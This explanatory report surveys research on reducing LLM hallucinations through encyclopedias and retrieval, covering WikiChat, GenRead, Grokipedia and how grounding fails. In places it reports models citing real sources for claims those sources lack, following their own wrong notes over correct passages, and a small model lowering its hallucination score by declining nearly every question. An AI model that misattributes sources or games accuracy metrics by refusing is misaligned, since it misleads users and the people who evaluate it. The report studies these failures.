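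A widely used checker called SAFE searches Google for each claim and reads the short snippets in the results. Fan and colleagues point out that a true claim can fail if the snippet omits the table or footnote that proves it, and a false claim can pass if the snippet is ambiguous. Two postgraduates judged whether sources backed claims, and they agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. SAFE matched their joint verdict 81.8% of the time, and a new checker that reads full documents, including PDFs, matched it 87.9% of the time.

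In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) used retrieval to answer questions about global statistics. The answers were short, typically two or three claims, so one mismatch in a unit or a year could lower an answer's score by a third or a half. Only 66.9% of the claims counted as supported, and Haque and colleagues attributed this to such mismatches.

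The choice of checker can also change the size of a result. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash gave the open model Qwen2.5-32B 80 questions that each require several linked facts, such as the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born. The model answered from memory in one condition, while in the other it had to look up each named thing in Wikidata and could read the Wikipedia article if Wikidata did not hold enough. Three automatic checkers compared the answers with references the researchers had compiled, mainly from Wikipedia.

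| Checker | Factual answers from memory | Factual answers with Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara's scoring model | 31 of 80 (38.75%) | 62 of 80 (77.5%) |
| AimonLabs' detection model | 26 of 80 (32.5%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| A language model as judge | 31 of 80 (38.75%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |

All three found a large improvement, so grounding clearly reduced invented facts. But one checker found 18 cases of invented material in the grounded answers, and another found 32 in the same answers. Some of the answers marked as errors were correct. A checker could mark an answer wrong because it named a real co-founder of an organisation who was not in the reference, or because it gave a historically correct country where the reference used the modern name.

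A fourth checker tested whether answers were faithful to the retrieved material, and it passed only 54 of 79. Five of the 25 that failed had passed the other three checkers, which suggests that the model sometimes answered correctly from what it learned in training, with little help from the database. Alsayyed and colleagues call their results exploratory because they used only 80 questions, all drafted by an AI system.

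### A comparison from cancer information

*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* shows how much the choice of source and the number of refusals can affect the figures. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao built six chatbots in 2024, running GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each with the website of Japan's Cancer Information Service, with the top ten Google results, and with no source. Medical professionals write and review the website, which is not an encyclopedia. Each chatbot received the same 62 questions in Japanese, 31 of which the website covered.

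When asked which hospital in one district of Sapporo could treat bile duct cancer, the chatbots without a source listed hospitals, including one that doesn't exist. GPT-4 with the cancer website as its source replied that the text contained no such information.

Nishisako and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained invented names, false information or claims without medical evidence that could cause harm. They mostly report hallucinations as a share of all the questions, including those that a chatbot declined. Dividing by the number of answers gives a different picture:

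| Source and model | Questions answered | Answers with hallucinations | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer website, GPT-4 | 22 of 62 | 0 | 0% |
| Cancer website, GPT-3.5 | 30 of 62 | 2 | 7% |
| Google, GPT-4 | 30 of 62 | 8 | 27% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 50 of 62 | 14 | 28% |
| No source, GPT-4 | 62 of 62 | 23 | 37% |
| No source, GPT-3.5 | 62 of 62 | 25 | 40% |

Google search cut GPT-4's hallucination rate from 37% to 13% by the first method, but only to 27% by the second. The rest of the improvement came from GPT-4 answering fewer questions. On the questions that the cancer website didn't cover, search made GPT-4 answer less often but no more reliably. Six of its 16 answers with Google contained hallucinations (38%), against 11 of 31 without a source (35%).

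The cancer website did much better on either count, but it had an advantage because half the questions came from its own pages, much as WikiChat's topics came from Wikipedia. The study was also small, and one researcher classified most of the answers, consulting a physician about the unclear ones.

### How much of the gap remains

Newer models know far more than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so grounding now has little left to correct on subjects that the web covers well. Fan and colleagues note that even without search, OpenAI's GPT-5 models, from 2025, could get the hallucination rate down to about 1% on LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics. GPT-4's rate of unsupported claims on WikiChat's head topics was 5.1%, though the two tests differ in their questions and judges.

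With web search, the best models answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. GPT-5-thinking with search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. About 3% of that test's answer key is probably wrong, so little room for improvement remains.

Fan and colleagues built a harder test, HalluHard, for this reason. It has 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming, and a second model asks follow-up questions. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. Outside programming, a claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't contain what the model attributes to it. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it says reference answers should not change over time.

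| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by less than a third for GPT-5.2. These figures are not comparable with WikiChat's 2.7% because the topics are more specialised, the open web is a messier source than Wikipedia, and a true claim with a wrong citation counts as a failure. That last rule especially penalises models without search, which have to recall citations from memory. Access to sources had not solved the problem by the end of 2025. Fan and colleagues found that models with search still often cited a real document for something it did not contain.

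The models of late 2026 recall more facts and guess less than those of a year earlier. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its recall test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The leading models scored only slightly above zero at launch, so they were inventing answers almost as often as they were correct. In the October 2026 version, which has harder questions, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 54, Claude Opus 5.5 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 46.

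Models with similar scores can invent facts at very different rates. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and hallucination rate imply about 59% right and 5% wrong, with partial answers or none for the rest. A source could therefore prevent many of Fable 5.1's inventions, but it would mostly help Gemini 4 Carbon give answers it would otherwise withhold.

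These tests allow only a rough estimate of how much of the 2023 gap remains. It has almost closed on popular subjects but has only narrowed on obscure ones, where recent models still fail to recall many facts even though they have stored most of Wikipedia's. Without a source, a model still has no more information about events after its training than GPT-4 had in 2023, so it can improve on those questions only by answering more often that it lacks the information.

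The same pattern appears when a small model uses search. Haque and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a system that tries to answer from memory, and if unsure searches trusted sites and then the wider web, and checks the result. A second model compared these answers with the small model's unaided ones. On questions about who held a post between two dates, it rated the search system's answer better in 72 of 86 valid cases and the unaided answer better in four. On general knowledge, the counts were 75 and 30 of 150. Grounding helps most with narrow facts and can make answers about common knowledge worse.

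### Refusals, delay and price

A grounded system that follows its instructions will decline to answer whenever its source lacks the answer. Six people in the WikiChat study complained that the system had not answered some of their requests directly. Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia did not contain the information these users wanted, so WikiChat was right to decline, but the users still went without an answer.

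Other refusals are mistakes. In the cancer study, GPT-4 declined nine of the 31 questions that the website covered. GPT-3.5 declined only one, but two of its answers contained hallucinations that GPT-4 avoided. Nishisako and colleagues suspect that the mistaken refusals came from faults in the search or in how they had stored the pages.

A low hallucination rate can mean very little on its own, because a model can lower its rate by refusing to answer. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' recall test was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small cannot hold many facts. It got that rate by declining to answer almost every question it couldn't get right.

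Checking every claim also takes time and money. Semnani and colleagues measured both in 2023:

| | Seconds per reply | Seconds per claim | Cents per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 5.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| WikiChat using GPT-4 | 26.6 | 7.4 | 19.6 |
| WikiChat using LLaMA | 7.6 | 2.3 | Negligible |

A reply cost about 71 cents with WikiChat and less than 2 cents without it. WikiChat also made more claims per reply, 3.6 on average compared with 2.5 for GPT-4. Five people in the user study complained about the wait. Almost all of the delay came from running the language model repeatedly, since searching Wikipedia took only about 0.2 seconds per reply.

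Prices and speeds have changed since then, but a design with many model calls will still cost more than one with a single call. Semnani and colleagues reduced the cost by training the small LLaMA model to do each stage without worked examples or written-out reasoning, and by merging the last two stages. This version ran on one graphics processor at almost GPT-4's speed, but its accuracy was six points lower than the full system's.

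Another saving is to search only when necessary. Haque and colleagues built a system that skipped the search for 20% of the general-knowledge questions because it was already confident in its answers. Skipping the search can let errors through when the model is confident but wrong.

### Accuracy and lost content

The easiest way to make fewer false statements is to say less. Suppose a model could write ten claims about a minor poet, and it correctly estimates that six of them each have a 95% chance of being true and the other four each have a 50% chance. If it writes all ten, 7.7 will be true on average, for a factual precision of 77%. If it writes only the first six, precision rises to 95%, but the reader loses about two true claims along with two false ones. Researchers call this the trade-off between factuality and informativeness.

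Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, tried to let users choose their own point on this scale. A user asks for a biography and states a required level c, such as 90%. The answer meets the requirement if

f(answer) ≥ c

where f is the answer's factual precision, judged against Wikipedia. The model should include as many facts as it can within that limit. The experiment used no retrieval, so it isolates what a model can do by selecting from parametric memory.

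Gong and colleagues found that telling Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, to include only information of which it was 90% confident did not make its biographies more precise. In a test on 183 people, 5.5% of the biographies reached 90% precision without the instruction and 3.8% did with it.

They then trained the model on edited versions of its own writing. For each of 500 other people, it wrote an ordinary biography, which GPT-4 split into separate facts. The researchers asked Mistral whether each fact was true or false and took the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. They removed the least certain facts one by one until the rest reached the required level, and GPT-4 joined what was left into a paragraph. Repeating this for levels from 10% to 100% produced 3,302 training examples, each pairing a request for a given level with a biography that met it.

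| Share of biographies that met the level | 80% required | 90% required | 100% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Instruction only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Instruction and training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

At the same precision, the trained model's biographies usually contained somewhat more facts than the untrained model's, although Gong and colleagues describe the two curves as close. The control over accuracy is also crude, since more than three quarters of the biographies missed the requested level, whichever it was. A user who wanted 90% would have done better to ask for 100%, because a fully accurate biography also meets a 90% requirement. A larger model with better-calibrated confidence might do much better, but Gong and colleagues did not test one.

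Grounding can ease the trade-off between accuracy and the number of claims in a reply, because a system can use the source to add claims as well as to remove unsupported ones. WikiChat's fact-check removed about a third of the claims that the language models wrote from memory, yet WikiChat's replies still contained more claims than GPT-4's. Combining the number of claims per reply with the overall accuracy gives about 3.5 supported and 0.1 unsupported claims per WikiChat reply, compared with 1.7 and 0.8 for GPT-4 alone.

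The results depend on the system's design. Semnani and colleagues also tested Atlas, an earlier retrieval-based model, which they adapted to the same copy of Wikipedia. It was 88.8% accurate, well above GPT-4 alone, but it made only 1.4 claims per reply and mainly copied from the passages it retrieved. GPT-4 rated its replies 2.8 out of 5 on average for how much information they gave, compared with 4.6 for WikiChat's.

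Even WikiChat seemed slightly less informative than GPT-4 on the subjects where grounding helped most. It scored 4.5 for informativeness on both tail and recent topics, while GPT-4 alone scored 4.8 on tail topics and 4.7 on recent ones. But the rater was instructed to ignore whether the information was true, so GPT-4 could get credit for invented details.

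## Can a model write its own reference text?

WikiChat lets a language model write from memory but keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. Other systems use a model's writing as the source. That source is either background notes that a model writes just before it answers a question or an encyclopedia that a model writes in advance for people and programs to consult.

### Notes written just before the answer

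In *Generate Rather Than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) replaced the search program with a language model. They tested their method, GenRead, on InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter forerunner of ChatGPT.

1. The model receives the question with an instruction such as "Generate a background document to answer the given question."
2. The same model receives the question again, now with that document, and an instruction to refer to the passage and answer.

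The original RAG formula sums over passages, weighting each by the retriever's score. It still applies here, with that weight replaced by the probability that the model writes the document. Summing over every document a model might write is impossible, so Yu and colleagues used only one, which the model generated by always choosing the most probable next token.

They scored answers by exact match, the percentage that agree with an accepted answer once trivial differences in form are removed.

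| InstructGPT, without training on the test sets | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| With text from a Google search | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| With its own notes | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |

The notes helped on all three sets of questions, although the model had no new information. They did about as well as Google on two sets and better on WebQ.

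GenRead's best-known results, 71.6 on TriviaQA and 54.4 on WebQ, come from a different setup, in which InstructGPT wrote ten documents per question and a separate reader with 3 billion parameters answered from those documents. The reader had been trained on thousands of example questions from each dataset. With ten Wikipedia passages instead, the same reader scored 66.3 and 50.8.

When a model writes ten documents from the same instruction, they tend to repeat each other. Yu and colleagues therefore turned example pairs of questions and documents into vectors and sorted them into ten clusters. For each document, they showed InstructGPT five examples from a different cluster, which encouraged it to produce different content.

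On Natural Questions, answers based on model-written documents scored 45.6, compared with 50.1 for answers based on Wikipedia. Yu and colleagues mainly blame the answer key, which reflects Wikipedia in 2018. For the person with the most Instagram followers, the key lists Selena Gomez, so GenRead's more recent answer, Cristiano Ronaldo, counted as wrong.

The notes are easy to use because the model writes them for the question. For a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god, the retriever found a passage about the ancient Olympic Games taking place at his sanctuary in Olympia. The passage contained the expected answer but didn't identify Zeus as the city's patron. InstructGPT's document did so explicitly. On TriviaQA, the first generated document contained an accepted answer for 69.6% of questions, compared with 53.2% for the first retrieved passage.

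Yu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A model that writes its own documents needs retraining to learn about new events or a new field. The documents can contain invented facts, and they vary less than retrieved passages, which may bias answers towards well-known names. Only the largest InstructGPT wrote documents that worked better than Wikipedia passages. The researchers estimate that writing ten documents takes about 3,000 times as much computation as one search, although the search system must first encode all of Wikipedia.

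### Recitation

A related method has the model reproduce a passage it may have seen in training. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares this to answering a closed-book exam question about the tenth decimal of π. A student has probably never read the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5", but may be able to recite 3.14159 26535 and count the decimals. It may likewise be easier for a model to continue text like that in its training data than to answer a question directly.

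Sun and colleagues showed a model a few questions paired with Wikipedia passages, then had it recite a passage for a new question and answer from that passage. They repeated this 20 times per question and took the most common answer. On Natural Questions, this raised exact match from 25.8% to 28.7% for Google's PaLM and from 31.5% to 35.8% for OpenAI's Codex.

Some of that gain must come from voting, because the ordinary method had only one attempt. The comparison is fairer on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several articles. PaLM scored 20.5% when it answered directly. With 20 rounds and a vote, it scored 23.7% using step-by-step reasoning and 26.5% using recitation.

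Sun and colleagues also wanted varied recitations without more errors, so they trained models to write a passage's "address" first, such as the second paragraph of the enforcement section in the article "Child support". The program picks the addresses partly at random, but the model then writes each passage using its most probable words. The address looks like a citation, but the method doesn't check that the paragraph exists or contains what the model recites.

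### How accurate are the notes?

The figures for GenRead don't measure the accuracy of its notes, because notes can contain the right answer and still be full of errors. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of its answers to Natural Questions by hand. For 29 of them, the answer key was outdated or incomplete. GenRead got 49 of the other 71 right, and eight of its 22 errors came from an invented fact in the notes.

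That is a low rate for short questions about mostly familiar subjects. Notes on harder subjects are probably worse. The tests of WikiChat and of ChatGPT's biographies showed that what models write from memory is least reliable on obscure topics, where they most need a source.

### Combining notes with retrieved text

Model-written and retrieved documents have different gaps, so a system can use both. When Yu and colleagues gave their trained reader a mixture of the two, its exact match score was on average 5.7 points higher than with retrieved passages alone.

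*Generate-then-Ground in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses retrieved text to correct what the model wrote. GPT-3.5 breaks a complex question into simpler ones and answers the first from memory. A search program then fetches documents, and the model reads them three at a time until it finds evidence. It cites the evidence and corrects its answer if necessary. The corrected answer goes into the next simple question.

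On HotpotQA, this system answered 47.3% of questions correctly. GenRead scored 36.8%, or 43.3% when it also broke questions into parts, and a method that used model-written and retrieved documents together scored 45.2%. Correcting the model's text added only about two percentage points over combining it with retrieved documents. Like RARR, the system keeps what the model wrote if it finds no relevant evidence, so an invented fact can pass into later steps.

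### When notes and Wikipedia disagree

Mixing retrieved and generated text helps only if the model can tell which text to trust. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, using questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. For each question, they took the top Wikipedia passage from a search program and had a model write a document of about the same length. They kept the questions where exactly one of the two texts led the model to the right answer, then gave the model both texts in random order.

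| Natural Questions | Correct when only the written text was right | Correct when only the Wikipedia passage was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 90.2% | 18.6% |

The model had answered every question in the last column correctly when it saw only the Wikipedia passage. Adding its own incorrect notes made more than four fifths of those answers wrong.

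For GPT-4, the model-written text was right in 1,120 of these conflicts and the Wikipedia passage in 763, so its preference for the model-written text had some basis. But GPT-4 was right only about 61% of the time after reading both texts, barely better than the 59% it would have scored by always trusting the model-written one.

Tan and colleagues found that agreement with a model's own memory is not the main reason it favours the notes. They selected questions on which the notes, the Wikipedia passage and the model's unaided answer all differed. GPT-3.5 still followed the notes in 68% of cases and Wikipedia in 13%, and it gave its unaided answer in less than 1%.

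Two other features of the texts mattered more. The notes repeated more of the question's wording than the Wikipedia passages did, and the preference for the notes grew with that difference. The notes were also complete, while the program that split Wikipedia into passages often cut explanations short. When the researchers cut the notes off in the same way, the preference weakened. On a scale from −1 (always follows Wikipedia) to 1 (always follows the notes), GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.75 to 0.48 and Llama 2's from 0.61 to 0.22.

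If that account is right, the preference should fade when the two texts carry the same content equally well, and two other studies suggest it does. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 paraphrase human-written passages instead of writing new ones. The researchers found no overall preference for a model's own version when the models answered questions from a pair of passages, but they did find one when the models rated passages. On Natural Questions, Llama 2 rated its own passages with false answers above human passages with true ones, while GPT-3.5 favoured the true ones when the instructions stressed suitability for answering the question.

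Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, gave four models the same Wikipedia pages in 14 versions, some of which other models had summarised or reworded. Whether a version still contained the answer mattered most. Among versions that did, who or what had written them made little difference.

The newest evidence suggests the opposite. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected web pages that ChatGPT had cited, asked GPT-5.2 Chat to answer a question from them, and turned one of its answers into an article. They then replaced one of the original pages with that article and asked the question again. The model cited its own article 38.9% of the time, other pages that a detector classed as AI-generated 9.4% of the time, and human-written pages 7.4% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also cited their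 own articles disproportionately.

This is partly because the article was written to answer that question. But when Druck and Smith adjusted for eight ratings of quality, including how directly a page answered, a gap of 26 percentage points remained. GPT-5.2 supplied those ratings, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the model was drawn to its own style or to content that matched its reasoning. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable preference for a model's own text over other models' text, so self-preference is still disputed.

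*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) found that Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 favour documents labelled as human-written, so a developer might offset some of the preference for model-written text by labelling documents honestly. However, the search program, or retriever, may already have favoured model-written documents when choosing what the model reads. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that ordinary training to recognise relevant passages can make a retriever favour model-written ones, even when they are longer than the human originals.

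### The circularity argument

Notes that a model writes from memory come from the same weights as its answer, whereas a search brings in text from outside the model. The notes should therefore be able to help the model recall what it already knows, but not to add new knowledge.

Information theory makes this precise. Let F be a fact about the world, W the model's weights, Q the question and N the notes. Once W and Q are fixed, the only thing that can still change the notes is the random choice of tokens, which has nothing to do with the fact. So

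I(F; N | W, Q) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Anyone who could read everything out of the weights would learn nothing about the fact from the notes. The model can't do that in one step, which leaves room for notes to help. They may also state something that no training document said, by combining facts the model has stored, but the weights already implied that conclusion.

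If the argument is right, writing before answering should help with facts a model has stored and do little for facts it hasn't. Calderon and colleagues measured storage and recall separately, so their results can test this. Among facts that models trained to reason, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could not recall directly, reasoning first recovered 40 to 65% of those a model had stored, but only 5 to 20% of those it apparently had not. The smaller figure is compatible with the argument, because a model can sometimes infer or guess an answer, and the storage test may have missed some stored facts.

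Reasoning is not quite the same as writing notes, but Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, show that facts from a model's reasoning can be used as notes. They took the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written before answering, extracted the facts it mentioned and deleted any that gave away the answer. Supplying the remaining facts as background, with reasoning switched off, recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model failed when it answered directly but succeeded when given a list of the earlier kings.

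Some of the benefit does not depend on the facts in the text. Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The extra text apparently lets the model do more computation. Earlier studies found no such effect in older models, so GenRead's gains in 2022 probably came from the content of the notes.

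Final answers were wrong more often when the reasoning contained a false fact. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of final answers were right when every checkable fact in the reasoning was right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On a set of simpler questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions inflate these gaps because they produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

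They also calculated that accuracy on SimpleQA would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% if a system kept only the attempts whose facts had passed a web search. The new information here comes from the search, so this is consistent with the rule that notes add nothing.

Models that reason before answering already do much of what GenRead did, so a separate instruction to write notes probably helps less in late 2026 than it did in 2022. But in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that telling reasoning models to "think step-by-step" slightly improved their recall of facts but not their mathematics, which suggests that they don't search their memory as well as they could. Further training also improved their recall.

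### A false belief that passes the check

One of GenRead's errors shows how circularity affects a score. The question was who died in the first episode of the television series *Stranger Things*. InstructGPT wrote in its notes that the Demogorgon, a monster from the Upside Down, kills Will Byers. The system answered "Will Byers", but the correct answer was Benny Hammond.

Suppose the system had replied in full, and a checker had split the reply into three claims:

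| Claim | Supported by the notes | True |
|---|---|---|
| Will Byers dies in the first episode. | Yes | No |
| The Demogorgon kills him. | Yes | No |
| The Demogorgon is a monster from the Upside Down. | Yes | Yes |

With the notes as the chosen source, factual precision is 3 ÷ 3, or 100%, and the reply is perfectly faithful, but this shows only that the reply matches the model's own notes. Only one of the three claims is true, the same as if the model had made them without notes.

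Checking the reply against an independent episode guide would expose both errors. Adding the guide to the model's input might not, because the models Tan and colleagues tested usually followed their own notes instead of a correct passage.

### When another model writes the notes

The equation above assumes that the same weights produce the notes and the answer. If a stronger model writes the notes, they can contain facts the reader never stored. GenRead, for example, scored 71.6 on TriviaQA when a model with 175 billion parameters wrote the notes for a reader with 3 billion. The notes gave the reader new facts, but the two models together still had only the facts stored in their weights. Checking an answer against the notes would then measure agreement with the stronger model, so that model's errors would pass as easily as its correct claims.

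If the writer works from real sources, the notes can contain facts that neither model stored. The risk is then that the writer leaves out what matters or adds something from memory. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, Llama 3.3 cut Wikipedia pages to 28% of their length on average, and Gemma 3, with the same instruction, cut them to 44%. A reader that sees only the summary can't recover an answer that the writer dropped. A developer can limit the damage by keeping the sources and linking each statement to the passage that supports it, so that a person or program can check the notes against something outside the model.

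### Encyclopedias compiled from sources

Several systems apply this idea to whole articles. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues at Stanford, 2024) describes STORM, a system that focuses mainly on research before writing. STORM uses Wikipedia articles on similar subjects to find the perspectives an article should cover. For each perspective, one instance of the model asks questions and another answers them from web sources. The system turns these conversations into an outline, then writes the article section by section, with citations.

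Experienced Wikipedia editors judged STORM's articles better organised than those of a simpler system that also retrieved sources. They also found that STORM's articles carried over bias from web sources and sometimes linked unrelated facts. Such links are hard to catch by checking each claim separately, because each fact may have a source even though the link has none.

WikiCrow, from the research organisation FutureHouse, writes articles about human genes from scientific papers. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox et al., 2024) reports that expert judges found WikiCrow's articles more accurate on average than the existing Wikipedia articles on the same genes. Specialised subjects like this favour a machine because the literature is large and few volunteers write about any one gene. The result is weak evidence about how a machine would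 do on history or politics, where sources conflict and an editor must decide how much weight each deserves.

In 2026 developers began to use the same approach for private collections, a pattern called the "LLM wiki". A model reads a folder of documents and writes a set of linked pages about them, which it updates as new documents arrive. To answer later questions, the model checks these pages first, so it doesn't have to reread everything. But an early misreading can spread to other pages if the model updates the wiki from its own text without rechecking the documents.

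### Grokipedia

The largest experiment of this kind is Grokipedia, a public encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025. It started with about 885,000 articles that xAI's model Grok had written or adapted. Readers can suggest changes but, unlike on Wikipedia, can't edit the articles directly.

Triedman and Mantzarlis compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025). Grokipedia's articles were much longer, but much of their content derived from Wikipedia, even in articles without the notice that credits Wikipedia under its licence. Articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more from their Wikipedia counterparts than other articles did. For an ordinary subject, a system that uses Grokipedia as its source may in effect be using a model's rewrite of Wikipedia. Agreement between the two is weak confirmation, because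 one probably copied the other.

Grokipedia's sources differ from Wikipedia's more than its text does. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cited far more websites that Wikipedia's editors class as generally unreliable or have blacklisted. Its references included dozens of links to sites such as the white-supremacist forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. Musk founded Grokipedia because he considers Wikipedia biased, so Wikipedia's ratings are not a neutral standard for judging it, but Triedman and Mantzarlis found the same pattern with quality ratings from outside scholars. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025) found fewer references per word in Grokipedia, which gives readers less to check its statements against. Both studies describe the site in its first weeks, and neither measured how many of its statements are false.

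Grokipedia's errors can also reach people who never visit it. *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times while answering more than a dozen questions, on subjects including Iranian institutions and the British historian Richard Evans. The newspaper chose the questions, so the result shows that such citations happen but not how often.

Druck and Smith report that a detector classed 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. Most of the questions were about comparing products, businesses or places, which attract a lot of marketing text, and detectors make mistakes. Even so, readers can no longer assume that a person wrote a cited web page. Someone checking a claim from Grokipedia has to read the sources its article cites, because the article may contain the kind of invented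 fact that grounding was supposed to prevent.

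## Why do invented facts survive when an encyclopedia is supplied?

A system grounded in an encyclopedia can still invent facts, even if every sentence in the encyclopedia is true. Its search program may miss the right passage or find one that doesn't answer the question. The model may also misread the passage it receives, rely instead on what it learned in training, or cite the passage for something it doesn't contain.

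### How small failure rates add up

Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90% of claims, and the model uses a passage correctly 95% of the time. The probability that a claim is right is then

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

If an answer makes ten claims, each independent of the others, the probability that all ten are right is 0.855¹⁰, or about 21%.

But the claims in one answer are rarely independent. If a biography rests on a single article, all ten claims depend on one search, and the probability that they are all right rises to 0.90 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 54%. The average number of right claims is 8.55 in both cases, but with a shared search many of the errors fall in the one answer in ten that has no useful source. For this reason, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, calculated their margins of error by resampling whole questions, since one answer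 in their data could contain up to seven claims.

The calculation also counts a claim as wrong whenever the search misses the relevant passage, but the model may still state the fact correctly without it. If that happens 40% of the time, the success rate per claim becomes 0.855 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895, and the probability that all ten claims are right is about 33%.

Omitting claims when retrieval misses the relevant passage makes a bigger difference. Suppose the system detects every miss and leaves out that claim. Errors then come only from passages that the model misuses, so each planned claim has a 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% chance of turning out false. The probability of an answer with no false claims is 0.955¹⁰, or about 63%, but the answer omits one planned claim in ten on average. If the system detects only half of the misses, the probability falls to about 37%.

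### Passages that the search misses

Some facts never enter the index. *RetGen* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) kept only the first two paragraphs of each Wikipedia article, because these usually summarise the rest. No search could then find a detail from further down the page.

A fact in the index may not be retrieved if other passages rank above it. Khan and Bhuyan retrieved five passages for each of 499 questions from Natural Questions, and for 37% of the questions all five came from the same document. If that was the wrong document, the model had no other retrieved text to use.

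*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) shows how a failed search affects an answer. The researchers built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, each question alone and then with the top-ranked Wikipedia paragraph.

| GPT-3's answer | Share of questions | How often the paragraph contained the answer |
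|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the paragraph | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with the paragraph | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without the paragraph | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and turned 10% from right to wrong. In most cases where it introduced an error, the retrieved paragraph didn't contain the answer, though it may have been accurate about another subject. The new errors were mostly about popular subjects, on which GPT-3 already did well without retrieval.

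The table also roughly gives the two rates in the calculation above. The paragraph contained the answer for about 42% of questions, and when it did, GPT-3 was right about 84% of the time. These rates are out of date because later systems search better and read more than one paragraph, but an irrelevant passage can displace a correct memory in other models too.

### Passages that don't settle the question

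A passage can be about the right subject, and even contain the words of the answer, without answering the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Paris could be in France or Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

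Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a program can do it while a system is running. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label 115 difficult cases, and it agreed with human labels 93% of the time. They then used the model to label standard test sets. In Musique, whose questions each need two to four linked facts, the 20 text snippets attached to each question contained too little information for 55.4% of the questions.

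A well-behaved model would decline in such cases. But supplying text made all three of the leading models less likely to decline:

| | Declined without text | Declined with text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Part of the fall in refusals to answer is what grounding should achieve, since the supplied text made many of the questions answerable. But the models also answered many questions that the text didn't settle, often wrongly. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of relevant-looking text makes a model more confident.

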